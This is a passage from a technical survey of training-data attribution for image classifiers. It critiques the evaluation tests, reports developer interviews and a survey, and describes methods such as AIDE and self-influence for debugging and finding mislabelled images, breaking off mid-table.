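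Hanawa and colleagues attribute the low scores of influence functions to the long gradients of unusual images. The version of RelatIF they used cancels the effect of gradient length. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, this raised the class score from 9% to 82%, which fits their explanation. On CIFAR-10 it raised the score only from 10% to 12%, so long gradients can't be the whole problem there. The influence estimates may be bad, or the images with the largest effects may often belong to other classes. The class test can't show which, because it doesn't measure the effects of training images.

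The pass/fail results of the randomization test are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The cosine across all hidden layers had a correlation of 0.09 on CIFAR-10, close to the ideal, but failed because its correlation was 0.78 on the digits. The early layers of an untrained network probably preserve much of the original image, so rankings that use them resemble rankings by pixels. The cosine of embeddings passed, although its correlation was 0.60 on one of the table datasets.

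### Passing all three tests without finding a cause

A ranking of training images can pass every test and still have nothing to do with what caused the prediction. For example, one could shuffle the training images with a random number generator seeded by the network's parameters. A separate program, with no connection to the network, would then move an image with the predicted label to the top, choosing one of the same kind of animal as the query if possible.

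A trained and an untrained network have different parameters, so their shuffles are unrelated and have a rank correlation near 0. The top image always has the predicted label, and for a correctly classified query it also has the right subclass. This ranking would score 100% on both plausibility tests and beat gradient cosine, even though removing its top image and retraining might not change the prediction.

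Gradient cosine is a more serious measure than this, but its near-perfect class score is still weak evidence about which training images caused a prediction. Much of that score comes from the arithmetic of the error lists, which favours images with the predicted label. When Hanawa and colleagues ranked training examples by the error lists alone, the ranking did about as well as chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient does add information about what the images show. But a training image can show the right thing without having had much effect on the prediction.

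The randomization test has a related weakness, because it checks only that the ranking of training images changes when the network changes, not that the new ranking is correct. No training image has affected an untrained network, so a faithful method would score every image zero, leaving no ranking to compare.

In any case, the CIFAR-10 experiments could hardly have tested which training images caused a prediction. Hanawa and colleagues first trained each network on all 50,000 training images, because accuracy was much lower otherwise, and then continued training on a random 5,000 of them. They ranked only those 5,000, so if one of the other 45,000 influenced a prediction most, no method could have ranked it first.

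A method that fails the randomization test can still identify training examples that affect a prediction. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) tests this with a small network trained on 500 examples. For 100 correctly classified test examples, the researchers computed attribution scores with four methods, using the trained network and, separately, one with random parameters. They then measured how the model's behaviour changed when they removed the top-ranked training examples. Even with scores from the untrained network, removing these examples changed the behaviour more than removing randomly chosen ones.

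The likely reason is that an untrained network still responds in similar ways to similar inputs, and similar training examples often do support each other. Kabra and colleagues saw something like this with fruit flies, where plain distance between features gave most of the improvement they got from their influence measure. A ranking that ignores the trained network can therefore be right about many of the network's predictions, but it can't reveal whatever is peculiar to that network, such as a reliance on the background, which is often what a developer wants to find.

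### Should the top image have the predicted label?

Hanawa and colleagues defend the class test by considering how a viewer would react. It seems illogical to say that a picture shows a cat because a similar picture shows a dog. They cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues on algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A viewer who sees the dog may think the network made a mistake and ignore a correct prediction.

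This is plausible, but Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who saw an algorithm make errors, not people who saw a correct prediction with an odd example beside it. A viewer might also be right to lose confidence. If the network's prediction for a cat depends on a picture of a dog, hiding that picture makes the network look more reliable than it is.

A separate argument for the class test concerns the network rather than the viewer. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, base the test on the intuition that training images of the same class are more likely than images of other classes to help the network reach a correct decision. This is surely true on average, but the test uses only the top-ranked image, which can be an exception.

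The antelope that the network labelled a deer shows how. In the earlier example, its error list for "deer", "antelope" and "horse" was (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05), and the best-matching deer had a product of 0.16 with it. Now add a training image of a horse, correctly labelled, which the network almost always takes for an antelope. Its error list is (0.02, 0.93, −0.95), and its product with the query's list is

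(−0.30 × 0.02) + (0.25 × 0.93) + (0.05 × −0.95) ≈ 0.18

If the embeddings are equally similar, the horse ranks above every deer. Training on the horse supports the label "deer" because it lowers the network's score for "antelope", the main rival label, on images like the query. A method that ranks the horse first is correct about the effect of a small training step but fails the class test.

Wrong predictions are a bigger problem for the test, because it compares the top image's label with the predicted label, not the true one. Hanawa and colleagues included a linear CIFAR-10 classifier that was right only 35% of the time, and gradient cosine scored 100% with it. So for roughly two-thirds of the queries, the top training image had the same wrong label as the prediction. If the network calls an antelope a deer, the viewer sees a training image of a deer. This explanation is consistent with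 what the network did and may well be faithful, but it also makes the error look reasonable.

A developer may need to see training images with neither the true label nor the predicted one. The four training images that Yeh and colleagues found for their misclassified antelopes had labels such as "zebra" and "elephant". Even if those labels did cause the network to prefer "deer", a method that ranked these images first would fail the class test on all twelve errors. A training image of an antelope mislabelled as a deer would pass, because the test uses the label in the training set.

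The class test is therefore reasonable for Hanawa and colleagues' purpose of choosing similar examples to show to users. A low score means that many of the examples will look strange, but it is not a good reason to reject a method that estimates effects. The test is least informative about errors, where an image from another class may be what the developer should see.

### Galleries of look-alikes

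Many papers support an attribution method with a gallery, which shows a few query images beside the training images that the method ranks highest. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) does this for four classifiers. Two are simple convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small pictures of clothing. The others are a ResNet-50 for 102 kinds of flowers and a vision transformer for 101 kinds of food. The paper presents the galleries as visual evidence that influence functions identify relevant training images.

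The supporting images mostly resemble the query. For a handwritten 0, the strongest supporting images are well-formed 0s, with an occasional 6. For a picture of samosas, the supporting images show other samosas with the same triangular shape and golden-brown colour. For colt's foot, a yellow flower, the supporting images have similar colours and structures, and the opposing images include dandelions and clematis.

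Zhu and Cangelosi interpret these results too generously. They take the opposing images as a sign that the method works both on the digits, where those images are "structurally dissimilar or ambiguous", and on the flowers and the food, where they resemble the query but belong to other classes. If both similar and dissimilar images count in the method's favour, it is hard to see what images would have counted against it.

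The supporting images aren't decisive either, because a search for the nearest embeddings would probably also find 0s for a 0 and samosas for a samosa. Influence functions may therefore have found only resemblance. The 6s are more interesting because an explanation based only on class wouldn't include them. Perhaps the network learned something about round strokes from the 6s that also helps with 0s, or perhaps the estimate is wrong. To find out, someone would have to retrain the network without the 6s.

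Galleries can still expose a method that shows the same few strange images for every query. They can also suggest what to test. If a gallery shows dandelion images as evidence against the label "colt's foot", a developer can add dandelion images to the training set, or remove some, and see whether the network confuses the two flowers more or less often.

A better experiment would pair each image in the gallery with a look-alike that the method ranked low. The researcher would retrain the classifier once without the gallery and once without the look-alikes, and repeat this with enough random seeds to average out the noise. If the prediction changed equally in both cases, the method would have found only similarity. This test is stricter than the usual comparison with random images of the same class, because most of those look less like the query than the gallery does.

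Zhu and Cangelosi do provide independent evidence, the LDS. They computed it using 100 subsets, each containing half of the training set, and averaged it over 2,000 test images. The LDS was 0.50 for the digits, 0.47 for the clothing, 0.46 for the flowers and 0.43 for the food. These results are much better evidence than the galleries that the influence scores contain information about the effects of training data, but they are weak evidence about the few images on display. Zhu and Cangelosi also give no LDS for another method, so we can't tell whether influence functions did better than a simple similarity search would have.

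### The tests in quanda

Researchers used to write their own versions of these tests, with different assumptions, so their results often couldn't be compared. Quanda is an open-source toolkit for running them in a standard way, mainly on image classifiers. It includes ready-made benchmarks, each combining a network, its training data and a test. Bareeva and colleagues sort the tests into three groups.

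*Ground-truth tests* compare the scores with the results of retraining. The LDS is the one they implement.

*Downstream tasks* measure whether the scores help with a particular job. A developer might need to do two of these jobs, finding mislabelled training images and finding training images that contain a shortcut. The other two tasks are the class and subclass tests. Quanda's documentation page *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* describes the class test as predicting the network's decision from its attributions. Nobody needs to do this, because the network already gives its decision, so a good score doesn't show that the images are useful to anyone.

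*Heuristics* check for properties a reasonable explanation should have. Two examples in the documentation are the model randomization test and a check of how often the same training images appear for different queries. The second check would detect a method whose lists always contain the same outliers.

Another heuristic comes closer to testing causes. It involves training a network on a large dataset plus a small, very different one whose images all have the same label. For example, the training set could combine animal photographs with a few hundred handwritten digits, all labeled "deer". When the network later calls a new digit a deer, it must have learned this from the added digits, so a faithful method should rank them highest. But a pixel search would probably find them too, since handwritten digits look nothing like animals. The test can therefore expose a method that misses an obvious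 cause, but it can't show whether a method that passes is tracing causes or just finding similar images.

Quanda also evaluates each method on a single trained network. This suits someone who wants to explain a prediction from that network, but it disadvantages methods such as TRAK, which normally averages over several networks. A poor result for TRAK in quanda may reflect the use of one network more than the method itself.

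### Do the same methods win on both kinds of test?

There is little reason to expect methods that do well on the class test to also do well on the LDS, so researchers can't assume that the class test can replace the LDS, even though it takes less computation. For example, a rule could give every training image with the predicted label a score of 1 and all others 0, breaking ties at random. This rule scores 100% on the class test. For the LDS on CIFAR-10, it predicts that a network's confidence in "deer" depends only on the number of deer in its training subset. Random halves of the training set contain about 2,500 deer each, and this number typically varies by only about 34. Such small differences can hardly explain why the networks' outputs differ, so the rule's LDS would probably be close to zero.

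The opposite is also possible, because the LDS can be high even when the top-ranked image is wrong. If that image always came from the wrong class, the class score would be 0%.

Although gradient cosine clearly did best on the class test, it could do better or worse than the plain dot product on the LDS. The LDS adds up the scores, so it depends on the differences in size that the cosine removes. But removing them also prevents a few images with huge gradients from dominating every sum. Only retraining can show which effect matters more for a given network.

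Results so far suggest that the two kinds of test favour different methods, though the evidence is indirect. Influence functions performed at chance on the class test for CIFAR-10, but with ASTRA and averaging they reached an LDS of 0.6 on the same dataset. The networks and calculations also differed, so some of the contrast may come from better estimates rather than from the tests. On handwritten digits, gradient cosine has an almost perfect class score, but its average scores did not correlate with the leave-one-out effects that Nguyen, Seo and Oh measured when the starting values varied. A method with a high class score can evidently still fail to predict what happens when an image is removed.

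DualView, the early version of DualXDA, shows how much a method's reputation can depend on the choice of test. Yolcu and colleagues evaluated it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using the class and subclass tests and tests for mislabelled images and an artificial shortcut, and found it comparable overall to competing methods. All four tests check whether the method ranks images of an expected kind highly, not what happens to a prediction after retraining without the images DualView selects. The results therefore give good reason to consider DualView for finding relevant examples quickly, but not for predicting the effect of deleting them.

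Comparing the methods properly requires running both kinds of test on the same network, and quanda makes this easier. The LDS takes the most computation of quanda's benchmarks, according to its *Benchmarks Tutorial*, but researchers can save the retrained networks' outputs and reuse them for every method. Testing another method on the same benchmark then requires only its attribution scores.

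## What developers ask for and which images to show

Retraining can establish whether an attribution is correct, but not whether anyone needs it. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with machine learning about what they would use such explanations for. In 2024, largely the same team surveyed 31 model developers.

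### Ten interviews and two accounts of them

The ten worked in fields such as health care, recruitment and self-driving cars. Six built models and four only used them. None had heard of training-data attribution.

The developers spent most of their time on data. They usually took a standard network with standard settings, then collected, checked and corrected the training data. When a model failed, they often traced the failure to faults in that data, such as missing entries, wrong labels, outdated records, or differences from the data the model was used on. Attribution research mostly tests for only one of these faults, wrong labels.

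The developers disagreed about which training examples they wanted to see. One wanted faulty examples and others wanted unusual ones. Another was interested in both examples near the boundary between two labels and those the model was most sure about. A list ranked by leave-one-out effect would meet only some of these requests. One developer doubted that any single example from a large dataset would be informative, and wanted to see relevant data at the level of a "collection".

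One of the users, a doctor, had seen heatmaps on lung scans. A heatmap might highlight the lower lungs beside the prediction "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung), but the doctor still would not know why the model had rejected other diagnoses, such as fluid around the lung. Training images could help explain this if they included examples of the rival diagnosis. The doctor was interested in seeing similar cases to judge how far to trust the model, but had hardly any time to look at explanations.

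The two papers describe the same interviews but differ about users. The 2023 paper reports that two chatbot users didn't know what data their systems had learned from, and that users were open to explanations based on training data. In the 2024 paper, Nguyen and colleagues cite the same two people as evidence that users generally aren't interested in training data, and conclude that attribution suits developers better. But people who don't know what data a system learned from may still care about it. Of the four users, only the doctor worked with a prediction model. The others used chatbots, and one of them also used a clustering tool. The interviews therefore give good reason to study developers, but very little evidence about people who receive an image classifier's predictions.

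### A mock debugging tool

For the survey, Nguyen and colleagues built an imitation of a debugging tool and asked developers to set it up in the way that would best help them understand an error. In one scenario the developer worked on a bird classifier, in the other on a model that assesses loan applicants. The tool showed one wrong prediction beside a panel of training examples, and the developer could change three settings:

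- *The action.* The tool could rank training examples by the effect of removing them, of changing their labels to the next most likely class, or of giving them ten times their usual weight. The last option stood in for collecting more examples like them.
- *The measure.* It could express the effect as a change in the loss, in the probability of the true label, or in the probability of the predicted label.
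- *The number.* It could show between one and ten examples.

The tool's data came from real retraining. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on bird photographs until it classified 57% of test images correctly, and picked errors from its most common confusions. They then removed, relabelled or upweighted each training image in turn, retraining the model each time. They kept the images whose effect was statistically significant and ranked them by how much the change helped with the error. Since separate effects don't necessarily add up, they also retrained after changing all the images in each displayed group together, and the tool showed the result.

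These rankings were rougher than they may have looked, because the significance test used three checkpoints from the end of training, which resemble each other more than separate training runs do. About one in twenty images with no effect would also pass such a test. This matters little because the survey asked what developers preferred to see, which Nguyen and colleagues say didn't require rigorous correctness.

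Their published percentages correspond to the following numbers of answers. For the birds, the percentages fit 30 answers rather than 31.

| Setting | Choice | Bird classifier | Loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Remove | 10 | 13 |
| | Change the label | 9 | 5 |
| | Give more weight | 11 | 13 |
| Measure | Loss | 18 | 11 |
| | Probability of the true label | 9 | 7 |
| | Probability of the predicted label | 3 | 13 |
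| Number | One | 0 | 0 |
| | Two to nine | 10 | 12 |
| | Ten | 20 | 19 |

Two thirds of the developers chose to see ten bird images, the most on offer, and nobody chose to see just one. Five was the next most popular number, with four answers. The three actions were about equally popular for the birds.

Nguyen and colleagues report no statistically significant preference for a measure in either scenario. This is surprising for the bird classifier, because a split at least as uneven as 18, 9 and 3 would occur only about 0.3% of the time by a chi-squared test if all three measures were equally popular. Correcting for nine such tests would raise this to only about 3%, so the developers probably did prefer the loss for the bird classifier. Some of them explained that the loss takes all the classes into account, while probabilities are easier to understand when there are only two. This fits the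 answers for the loan model, where the probability of the predicted label was slightly more popular than the other measures.

Most attribution research studies the effect of removing one example, measured by the loss. Nobody chose this combination in either scenario. This follows directly from the fact that nobody wanted a single example, so it isn't a verdict against the field as a whole. Developers chose removal and loss with more than one example 11 times. The tool also offered 90 combinations, so if people had chosen at random, there would have been about an even chance that none of the 61 answers was the standard one.

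The preference for ten is harder to dismiss, but it has more than one possible explanation. Developers said that a group gives a better overview of an error and lets them check their own theory of what went wrong. They also wanted the group to be varied but small enough to manage. However, the number setting determined both how many examples the developer saw and how many the tool changed in its simulated fix. Some participants tried all the options and submitted the one with the largest improvement. Changing ten images will often help more than changing one, so some may have chosen ten for the larger improvement and not because they wanted to see ten images. Ten was also the maximum, so we can't tell from the survey whether they would have preferred more.

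The action they chose depended on what they thought had caused the error. Someone who suspected wrong labels wanted to remove or correct images, and someone who thought the training set lacked variety wanted to add some. Upweighting is a poor substitute for adding images, because giving ten times the weight to one photograph of a rare bird from the front adds no information about how the bird looks from behind. A tool that ranks images only by the effect of removing them could still point a developer who wants to add images to the relevant part of the data, but it wouldn't estimate the effect of adding new photographs.

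Nguyen and colleagues again recruited through their contacts, who passed on the survey link, and advertised on social media. Several participants found the interface unfamiliar. Most importantly, the survey recorded what developers said would help them. It didn't measure whether developers who saw ten images understood the error better, or fixed it more often, than those who saw one.

### Choosing images to suit the purpose

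The simplest way to choose ten images to display is to take those with the ten highest scores, but they may all show nearly the same thing. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that picks a varied set and adapts it to what the viewer is trying to find out.

AIDE starts from influence functions and sorts the training images into four groups, according to whether an image supports or opposes the prediction and whether its label matches the prediction. Nematov and colleagues illustrate its use with a well-known kind of fault, in which a classifier for huskies and wolves learns to rely on snow because most of the wolves were photographed in it. If this classifier calls a husky in snow a wolf, the groups might contain these images:

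| Group | Effect on "wolf" | Label | Likely images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Supports | Wolf | Wolves in snow |
| Support by contrast | Supports | Husky | Huskies without snow |
| Oppose | Opposes | Husky | Huskies in snow |
| Oppose by contrast | Opposes | Wolf | Wolves unlike the query, with or without snow |

A training image of a husky on grass can support the prediction "wolf" for a husky in snow because it helps the network associate grass with huskies, which leaves snow as a sign of wolves. Images like this would fail the identical class test, but here they help explain the prediction. A viewer who saw only wolves in snow might attribute the prediction to something else, such as the animals' fur or posture. Seeing huskies without snow in the second group and huskies in snow in the third makes snow a much more likely explanation.

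With only two labels, an image that supports one must oppose the other. If p is the probability of "wolf", then

influence on "wolf" = −((1 − p)/p) × influence on "husky"

At p = 0.9, an image with an influence of 0.01 on "wolf" has an influence of −0.09 on "husky", so the ranking for one label is exactly the reverse of the other's. This no longer holds with three or more labels, and the group names also fit less well. Nematov and colleagues explain "support by contrast" as images that the query would have to resemble more to get the opposite outcome. Suppose a picture of a horse supports "deer" for a picture of an antelope by weakening "antelope". Making the query more like the horse would produce "horse", which isn't the alternative being considered.

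The groups AIDE shows depend on the viewer's purpose. For a prediction the viewer believes is correct, it shows the two supporting groups to clarify where the boundary between the labels lies. For an ambiguous image, it shows the support and oppose groups so the viewer can compare the case for each label. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups.

This works for a developer, who usually knows the right answer. It is riskier for the doctor, who has to judge whether the prediction is right before choosing which images to see. A doctor who wrongly accepts a diagnosis would see only the supporting images, not the opposing ones that might have raised doubts. It would be safer to show some opposing images whenever nobody has confirmed the label.

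Within each group, AIDE first discards all but the most extreme scores. It finds the range that contains the middle half of the scores, and keeps an image only if its score lies more than three times the width of that range beyond either end. If the middle half lies between −0.001 and 0.001, the width is 0.002, so the image needs a score above 0.007 or below −0.007. AIDE then builds each group's display one image at a time, looking for the set with the highest value of

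0.2 × (sum of the sizes of the influences) + 0.8 × (sum of the similarities to the query) + 0.5 × (diversity of the set)

Similarity is the cosine of the embeddings, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images in the set.

Suppose AIDE has already chosen one image of a wolf and is choosing the next from two candidates (the numbers here are invented). Candidate A has an influence of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to the query, but it nearly duplicates the chosen image, with a similarity of 0.98 to it. Candidate B has an influence of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.80 to the query, but only 0.40 to the chosen image. Influence and similarity to the query add 0.94 to A's score and 0.78 to B's. Diversity adds 0.01 to A's score and 0.30 to B's, so AIDE chooses B, which totals 1.08 compared with 0.95 for A.

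The same comparison can come out differently when AIDE chooses the tenth image. Ten images form 45 pairs, and the new image belongs to only nine of them. If A had a similarity of 0.98 to each of the nine images already chosen, and B had a similarity of 0.40, diversity would give B an advantage of only about 0.06. A's lead of 0.16 would outweigh that, so AIDE would add A, the near-copy. Nematov and colleagues report that the exact weight on diversity made little difference to their explanations as long as it wasn't zero, but a developer who wants ten varied images would probably have to raise it.

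The large weight on similarity to the query is meant to exclude the mislabelled and unusual images that top many influence rankings, unless they resemble the query. RelatIF also lowers the rank of such images, but does so whether or not they are relevant. Nematov and colleagues tested the difference on text messages by planting a rule in the training data that French messages are usually spam. They added 110 French messages, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as legitimate. For a French test message that follows the rule, the supporting list should contain the French spam, and the opposing list should contain the legitimate French messages.

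They planted a similar rule for short messages with a question mark. The results are the share of each list that consisted of the right messages:

| Method | French, supporting | French, opposing | Short questions, supporting | Short questions, opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| Influence functions | 93% | 91% | 52% | 74% |
| RelatIF | 59% | 25% | 22% | 10% |

RelatIF did badly because the exceptions have a high loss, so it treated them as outliers. This is a good argument against normalising scores when the developer is looking for inconsistent labels, but a weaker argument for AIDE, because ordinary influence functions did about as well on the French messages. A plain search for similar embeddings might also have returned mostly French messages, but Nematov and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison. They ran this test only on text.

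Nematov and colleagues also evaluated several aspects of AIDE in a user study. They conclude from all their evaluations that AIDE overcomes limitations of earlier methods and has the traits an explanation method should have.

### Marking part of a training image

Even with a well-chosen training image, the viewer has to guess which part of it mattered. From a photo of a wolf in snow, the network may have learned about snow, muzzles or both. One of the interviewed developers suggested combining training data attribution with heatmaps, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend studying this because many developers already know feature attribution. Training feature attribution combines the two by placing the heatmap on the training image.

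A training image's score depends on its pixels through its gradient, so one way to make the heatmap is to hold the network and the query fixed and calculate how much a small change in each training pixel would change the score. Koh and Liang used this kind of derivative to choose how to alter training images to flip predictions, whereas the heatmap only shows where the score is most sensitive. If the bright areas lie on the snow in most of the top-ranked wolf images, the developer has a specific suspicion to investigate.

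Any error in the score carries over to the heatmap. The heatmap also shows only how the score responds to small changes in the image, so it can miss a region that matters as a whole. Slightly darkening one pixel of a snowfield may barely affect the score, even if replacing all the snow with grass would change it noticeably.

Retraining can also check the heatmap. The researcher covers the marked region in the training image, retrains, and compares the effect on the query with the effect of covering an equally large region elsewhere in the same image. This is hardly practical for a single image. Because of training noise, measuring the effect of one whole image can take hundreds of runs, and measuring a region responsible for half of that effect would take about four times as many for the same relative precision. It makes more sense to cover the same kind of region, such as the snow, in many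 training images at once. But a grey rectangle that appears only on wolves is a new feature the network could learn, so the researcher should put similar rectangles on the huskies too.

### What ten images leave out

Suppose an attribution method estimates how much each training image adds to the margin by which "deer" beats the other labels. The display shows the ten most influential images in the training set, which add 0.03 each, or 0.3 together. Another 4,990 images of deer add only 0.001 each but 4.99 together, so the ten shown provide less than 6% of the support. For a different query, the top ten might provide 60%. The two displays would look the same, but if the network were trained without the ten images shown, it would probably still predict "deer" in the first case and might not in the second.

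AIDE's filter makes this harder to notice because it discards small scores before choosing images. If the scores followed a bell curve, the filter would usually keep none of 50,000 images. A developer would then have to loosen it to fill the display, and the ten images shown would hardly differ in influence from thousands of others. An empty display would be more informative, since it would mean that no small group of images stands out.

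A varied selection usually accounts for even less of the total support than the ten highest scores, because it skips influential images that resemble ones already chosen. It gives a better overview of the kinds of images involved, which is what many of the surveyed developers wanted, but it is less useful as a list of images to delete. A display could give each image's rank, so that a viewer who sees the ranks 1, 4, 37 and 210 knows that the method has left out many images with higher scores.

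The simplest addition is a caption stating what share of the estimated support the displayed images provide. The caption for the first deer could read, "These 10 images provide about 6% of the estimated support for this label. The other 94% comes from 4,990 images with small effects." Each image could also represent a cluster of similar ones, with a note such as "one of 340 deer in woodland, together 15% of the support". Nguyen and colleagues suggest forming groups that make sense to the user, for example by true or predicted class.

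Such percentages require scores that can be added up, which rules out the cosine of gradients. A good LDS doesn't guarantee meaningful percentages either, because shifting every score by the same amount changes the total support but not the LDS. A caption based on leave-one-out effects would understate the share of near-duplicates.

A developer who is going to retrain anyway can remove the displayed group and report the measured result instead of adding up scores. The mock debugging tool did this for its small bird classifier and also showed how much the result varied between checkpoints. From a caption such as "Without these 10 images, the probability of 'deer' fell from 0.70 to 0.69, with a typical variation of 0.03 between runs", the developer could see that deleting the images is unlikely to fix the error. Some of the surveyed developers worried instead that changing a large group might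 alter the network so much that the original attributions no longer applied. Reporting the network's overall accuracy before and after the removal would at least reveal large changes of that kind.

Several participants pointed out that one wrong prediction is often part of a wider problem, and wanted to trace groups of similar errors together. With influence functions this takes little extra work. The score is linear in the query's gradient, so averaging the gradients of twelve misclassified antelopes and computing the scores once gives the same result as scoring all twelve separately and averaging. Training images that matter for every error keep their high scores, while those that rank highly for only one mostly drop down the list. The developer still sees only ten images, but they now concern a mistake the network makes repeatedly. After retraining without them, the developer can check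 twelve predictions instead of one.

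## Finding mislabelled images and shortcuts

Developers usually trace an error so that they can repair the training data. They take one or more wrong predictions, list the training images that counted against the right answer, inspect them, and form a hypothesis about the fault. Depending on the hypothesis, they relabel, remove or collect images. They then retrain the network and check both the original errors and the other classes.

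### From an error to a repair

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) examined a photograph of a sheep that their network had classified as a dog. To find out what kept the network from predicting the true label, "sheep", they scored the training images for that label by the cosine similarity of gradients and looked at the most negative scores. The two lowest-scoring images were a dalmatian that looks like the sheep and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together. A heatmap on the second photograph highlighted the dog.

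The two images need different repairs. The dalmatian is a real dog, so deleting it might help the classifier with this sheep but make it worse at recognising other dalmatians. Adding photographs of similar sheep is safer. For the photograph with both animals, the developer could crop the picture or allow several labels per image. If the list had contained a sheep labelled "dog", correcting the label would usually help more than deleting the image, because the image would then support the right answer. Bacha and George did not repair the data and retrain, so their example shows how to reach a hypothesis but not whether it is right.

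If every image on the list is correct, the training set probably lacks images like the query, and the developer has to collect some. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues tested this repair on 160 ImageNet classes that even accurate networks often get wrong. They collected about 950,000 images by searching Flickr for the class names, which served as rough labels. They then gathered 1,031 images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, the seed errors, and held out another 719 misclassified images. For each seed error, they added up to 46 similar images from the search results for the right class to the training set, and then they retrained on the enlarged set. The held-out errors were not used to find similar images, so they show whether the repair works beyond the seed errors.

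| Images added to the training set | Accuracy on held-out errors | Accuracy on the ImageNet test set, same 160 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.9% |
| Random search results for each class | 20.2% | 63.9% |
| All search results | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| Search results similar to the seed errors | 29.6% | 64.6% |

The original network scores 0% only because Singla and colleagues chose images it got wrong. A retrained network gets some of them right by luck, and more photographs of any kind may also help. The fair comparison is therefore with adding random search results, and by that measure choosing similar images helps by about 9 percentage points, not 30. Adding everything fixed more of the held-out errors than adding random images did, but it lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by almost 14 points because so many of the rough labels were wrong. A developer who checked only the held-out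 errors would have missed that drop.

Singla and colleagues measured similarity with the embeddings of a separate network, so their repair does not use attribution. It is still a good model for testing a repair that does. The developer can set aside half of the known errors before tracing the rest to training images.

### Damage to other classes

In *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) calculate a training image's influence separately for each class. For every CIFAR-10 class, they removed the 10% of training images with the most harmful influence on that class and retrained a ResNet-9. Accuracy on the chosen class rose, but the effects on the other classes were mixed. The summed influence of the removed images predicted these side effects fairly well, with a rank correlation above 0.8 across all classes, so a developer can roughly forecast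 them before retraining.

Measuring the damage afterwards requires a suitable baseline. In another experiment, Nahin and colleagues divided about 55,000 ImageNet photographs into eleven broad classes. They changed the weights of the training images for one pass through the data, to help four of these classes. They report accuracy before and after that pass, but an ordinary pass from the same starting point also changed the accuracy of every class:

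| Class | Before | After an ordinary pass | After the weighted pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (meant to improve) | 26.7% | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| 4 (not meant to change) | 54.6% | 61.4% | 48.1% |
| 2 (not meant to change) | 54.4% | 41.5% | 49.7% |

The weights appear to have raised class 10 by 13.7 points and lowered class 4 by 6.5 when compared with the starting point, but they raised class 10 by only 7.7 points and lowered class 4 by 13.3 when compared with the ordinary pass. They also appear to have lowered class 2, but it would have fallen further without them. To judge a repair, the developer should train a second network in the same way on the unrepaired data, preferably with several random seeds for each network.

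### Ranking images by self-influence

Developers can also search for wrong labels without waiting for an error. They can rank the training images by self-influence, treating each image as its own query in the influence formula:

self-influence of i = (1/n) gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

If a photograph of a horse is labelled "deer", the other horse images in the training set lead the network to predict "horse", and almost nothing except the photograph itself supports "deer". Training without that photograph would sharply raise the loss on it. Leaving out a typical deer changes little, because thousands of other deer images support its label. Sorting the training set by self-influence, the effect of each image on its own loss, should therefore bring the mislabelled images to the top.

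Koh and Liang introduced this use of influence functions in 2017, with a spam filter rather than an image classifier. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails and simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong label. Checking in order of self-influence fixed the labels sooner than checking in order of training loss, and both were faster than a random order. Later researchers adopted the experiment as a standard test of attribution methods. Garima and colleagues made it more realistic by changing each chosen label to the wrong class to which the network gave the highest probability, so that a horse would be labelled a deer rather than a truck.

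Training loss is a natural alternative to self-influence because it needs only the network's prediction for each training image, and the two are closely related. If we consider only the last layer and leave out the Hessian, an image's self-influence is the squared length of its error list times the squared length of its embedding. With two labels, the squared length of the error list is 2(1 − p)², where p is the predicted probability of the image's own label. Both this quantity and the loss rise as p falls, so self-influence and the loss rank images identically if their embeddings have equal length.

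With more than two labels, ranking images by self-influence can give a different order from ranking them by loss. Suppose the network gives two training images a probability of 0.1 for their own labels, so both have a loss of 2.30. For the first image, it puts the remaining 0.9 on a single other label, and the squared length of the error list is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. For the second, it spreads the 0.9 evenly over nine labels, and the squared length is 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90. Self-influence therefore ranks the first image higher. This is sensible, because a high probability on one other label suggests that the image is mislabelled, while an even spread suggests that the picture is blurry.

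Including the Hessian raises the rank of images unlike the rest of the training set. Some of these have wrong labels, but others are just rare. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) explain that the two can't be told apart from the data alone where examples are sparse. If a region contains three examples with one label and a fourth with another, the fourth may be a mistake or the only example of an exception. They note that such exceptions account for the last few percent of accuracy in the best classifiers and contain most of the information about under-represented groups. A developer who deleted the top-ranked images without checking them would lose these exceptions.

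Both signals also depend on when the developer measures them. A network that trains for long enough can fit wrong labels too, and then the loss and the gradient on a mislabelled image are both close to zero. Area under the margin, which *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) presents as a popular example, avoids this by averaging the margin for the image's assigned label over several checkpoints. In an invented example, a mislabelled image has margins of −4, −1 and 5 at three checkpoints, and a correctly labelled one has 2, 4 and 5. Their margins are the same at the last checkpoint, but their averages are 0 and 3.7. TracIn's self-influence also combines several checkpoints, by adding up the squared gradient lengths.

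Even so, *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) notes that mislabelled images can have shorter gradients than correctly labelled ones, so both influence functions and TracIn can miss them. It proposes instead training the network a little further on each image and measuring how much the loss on that image changes. The loss on a correctly labelled image changes little because similar images already support its label.

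### Does attribution find more wrong labels than the loss?

Most tests report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Ranking the images at random gives 0.5 on average. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave random labels to 10% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then used all 1,000 to fine-tune a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They averaged the results over three versions of the corrupted data.

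| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
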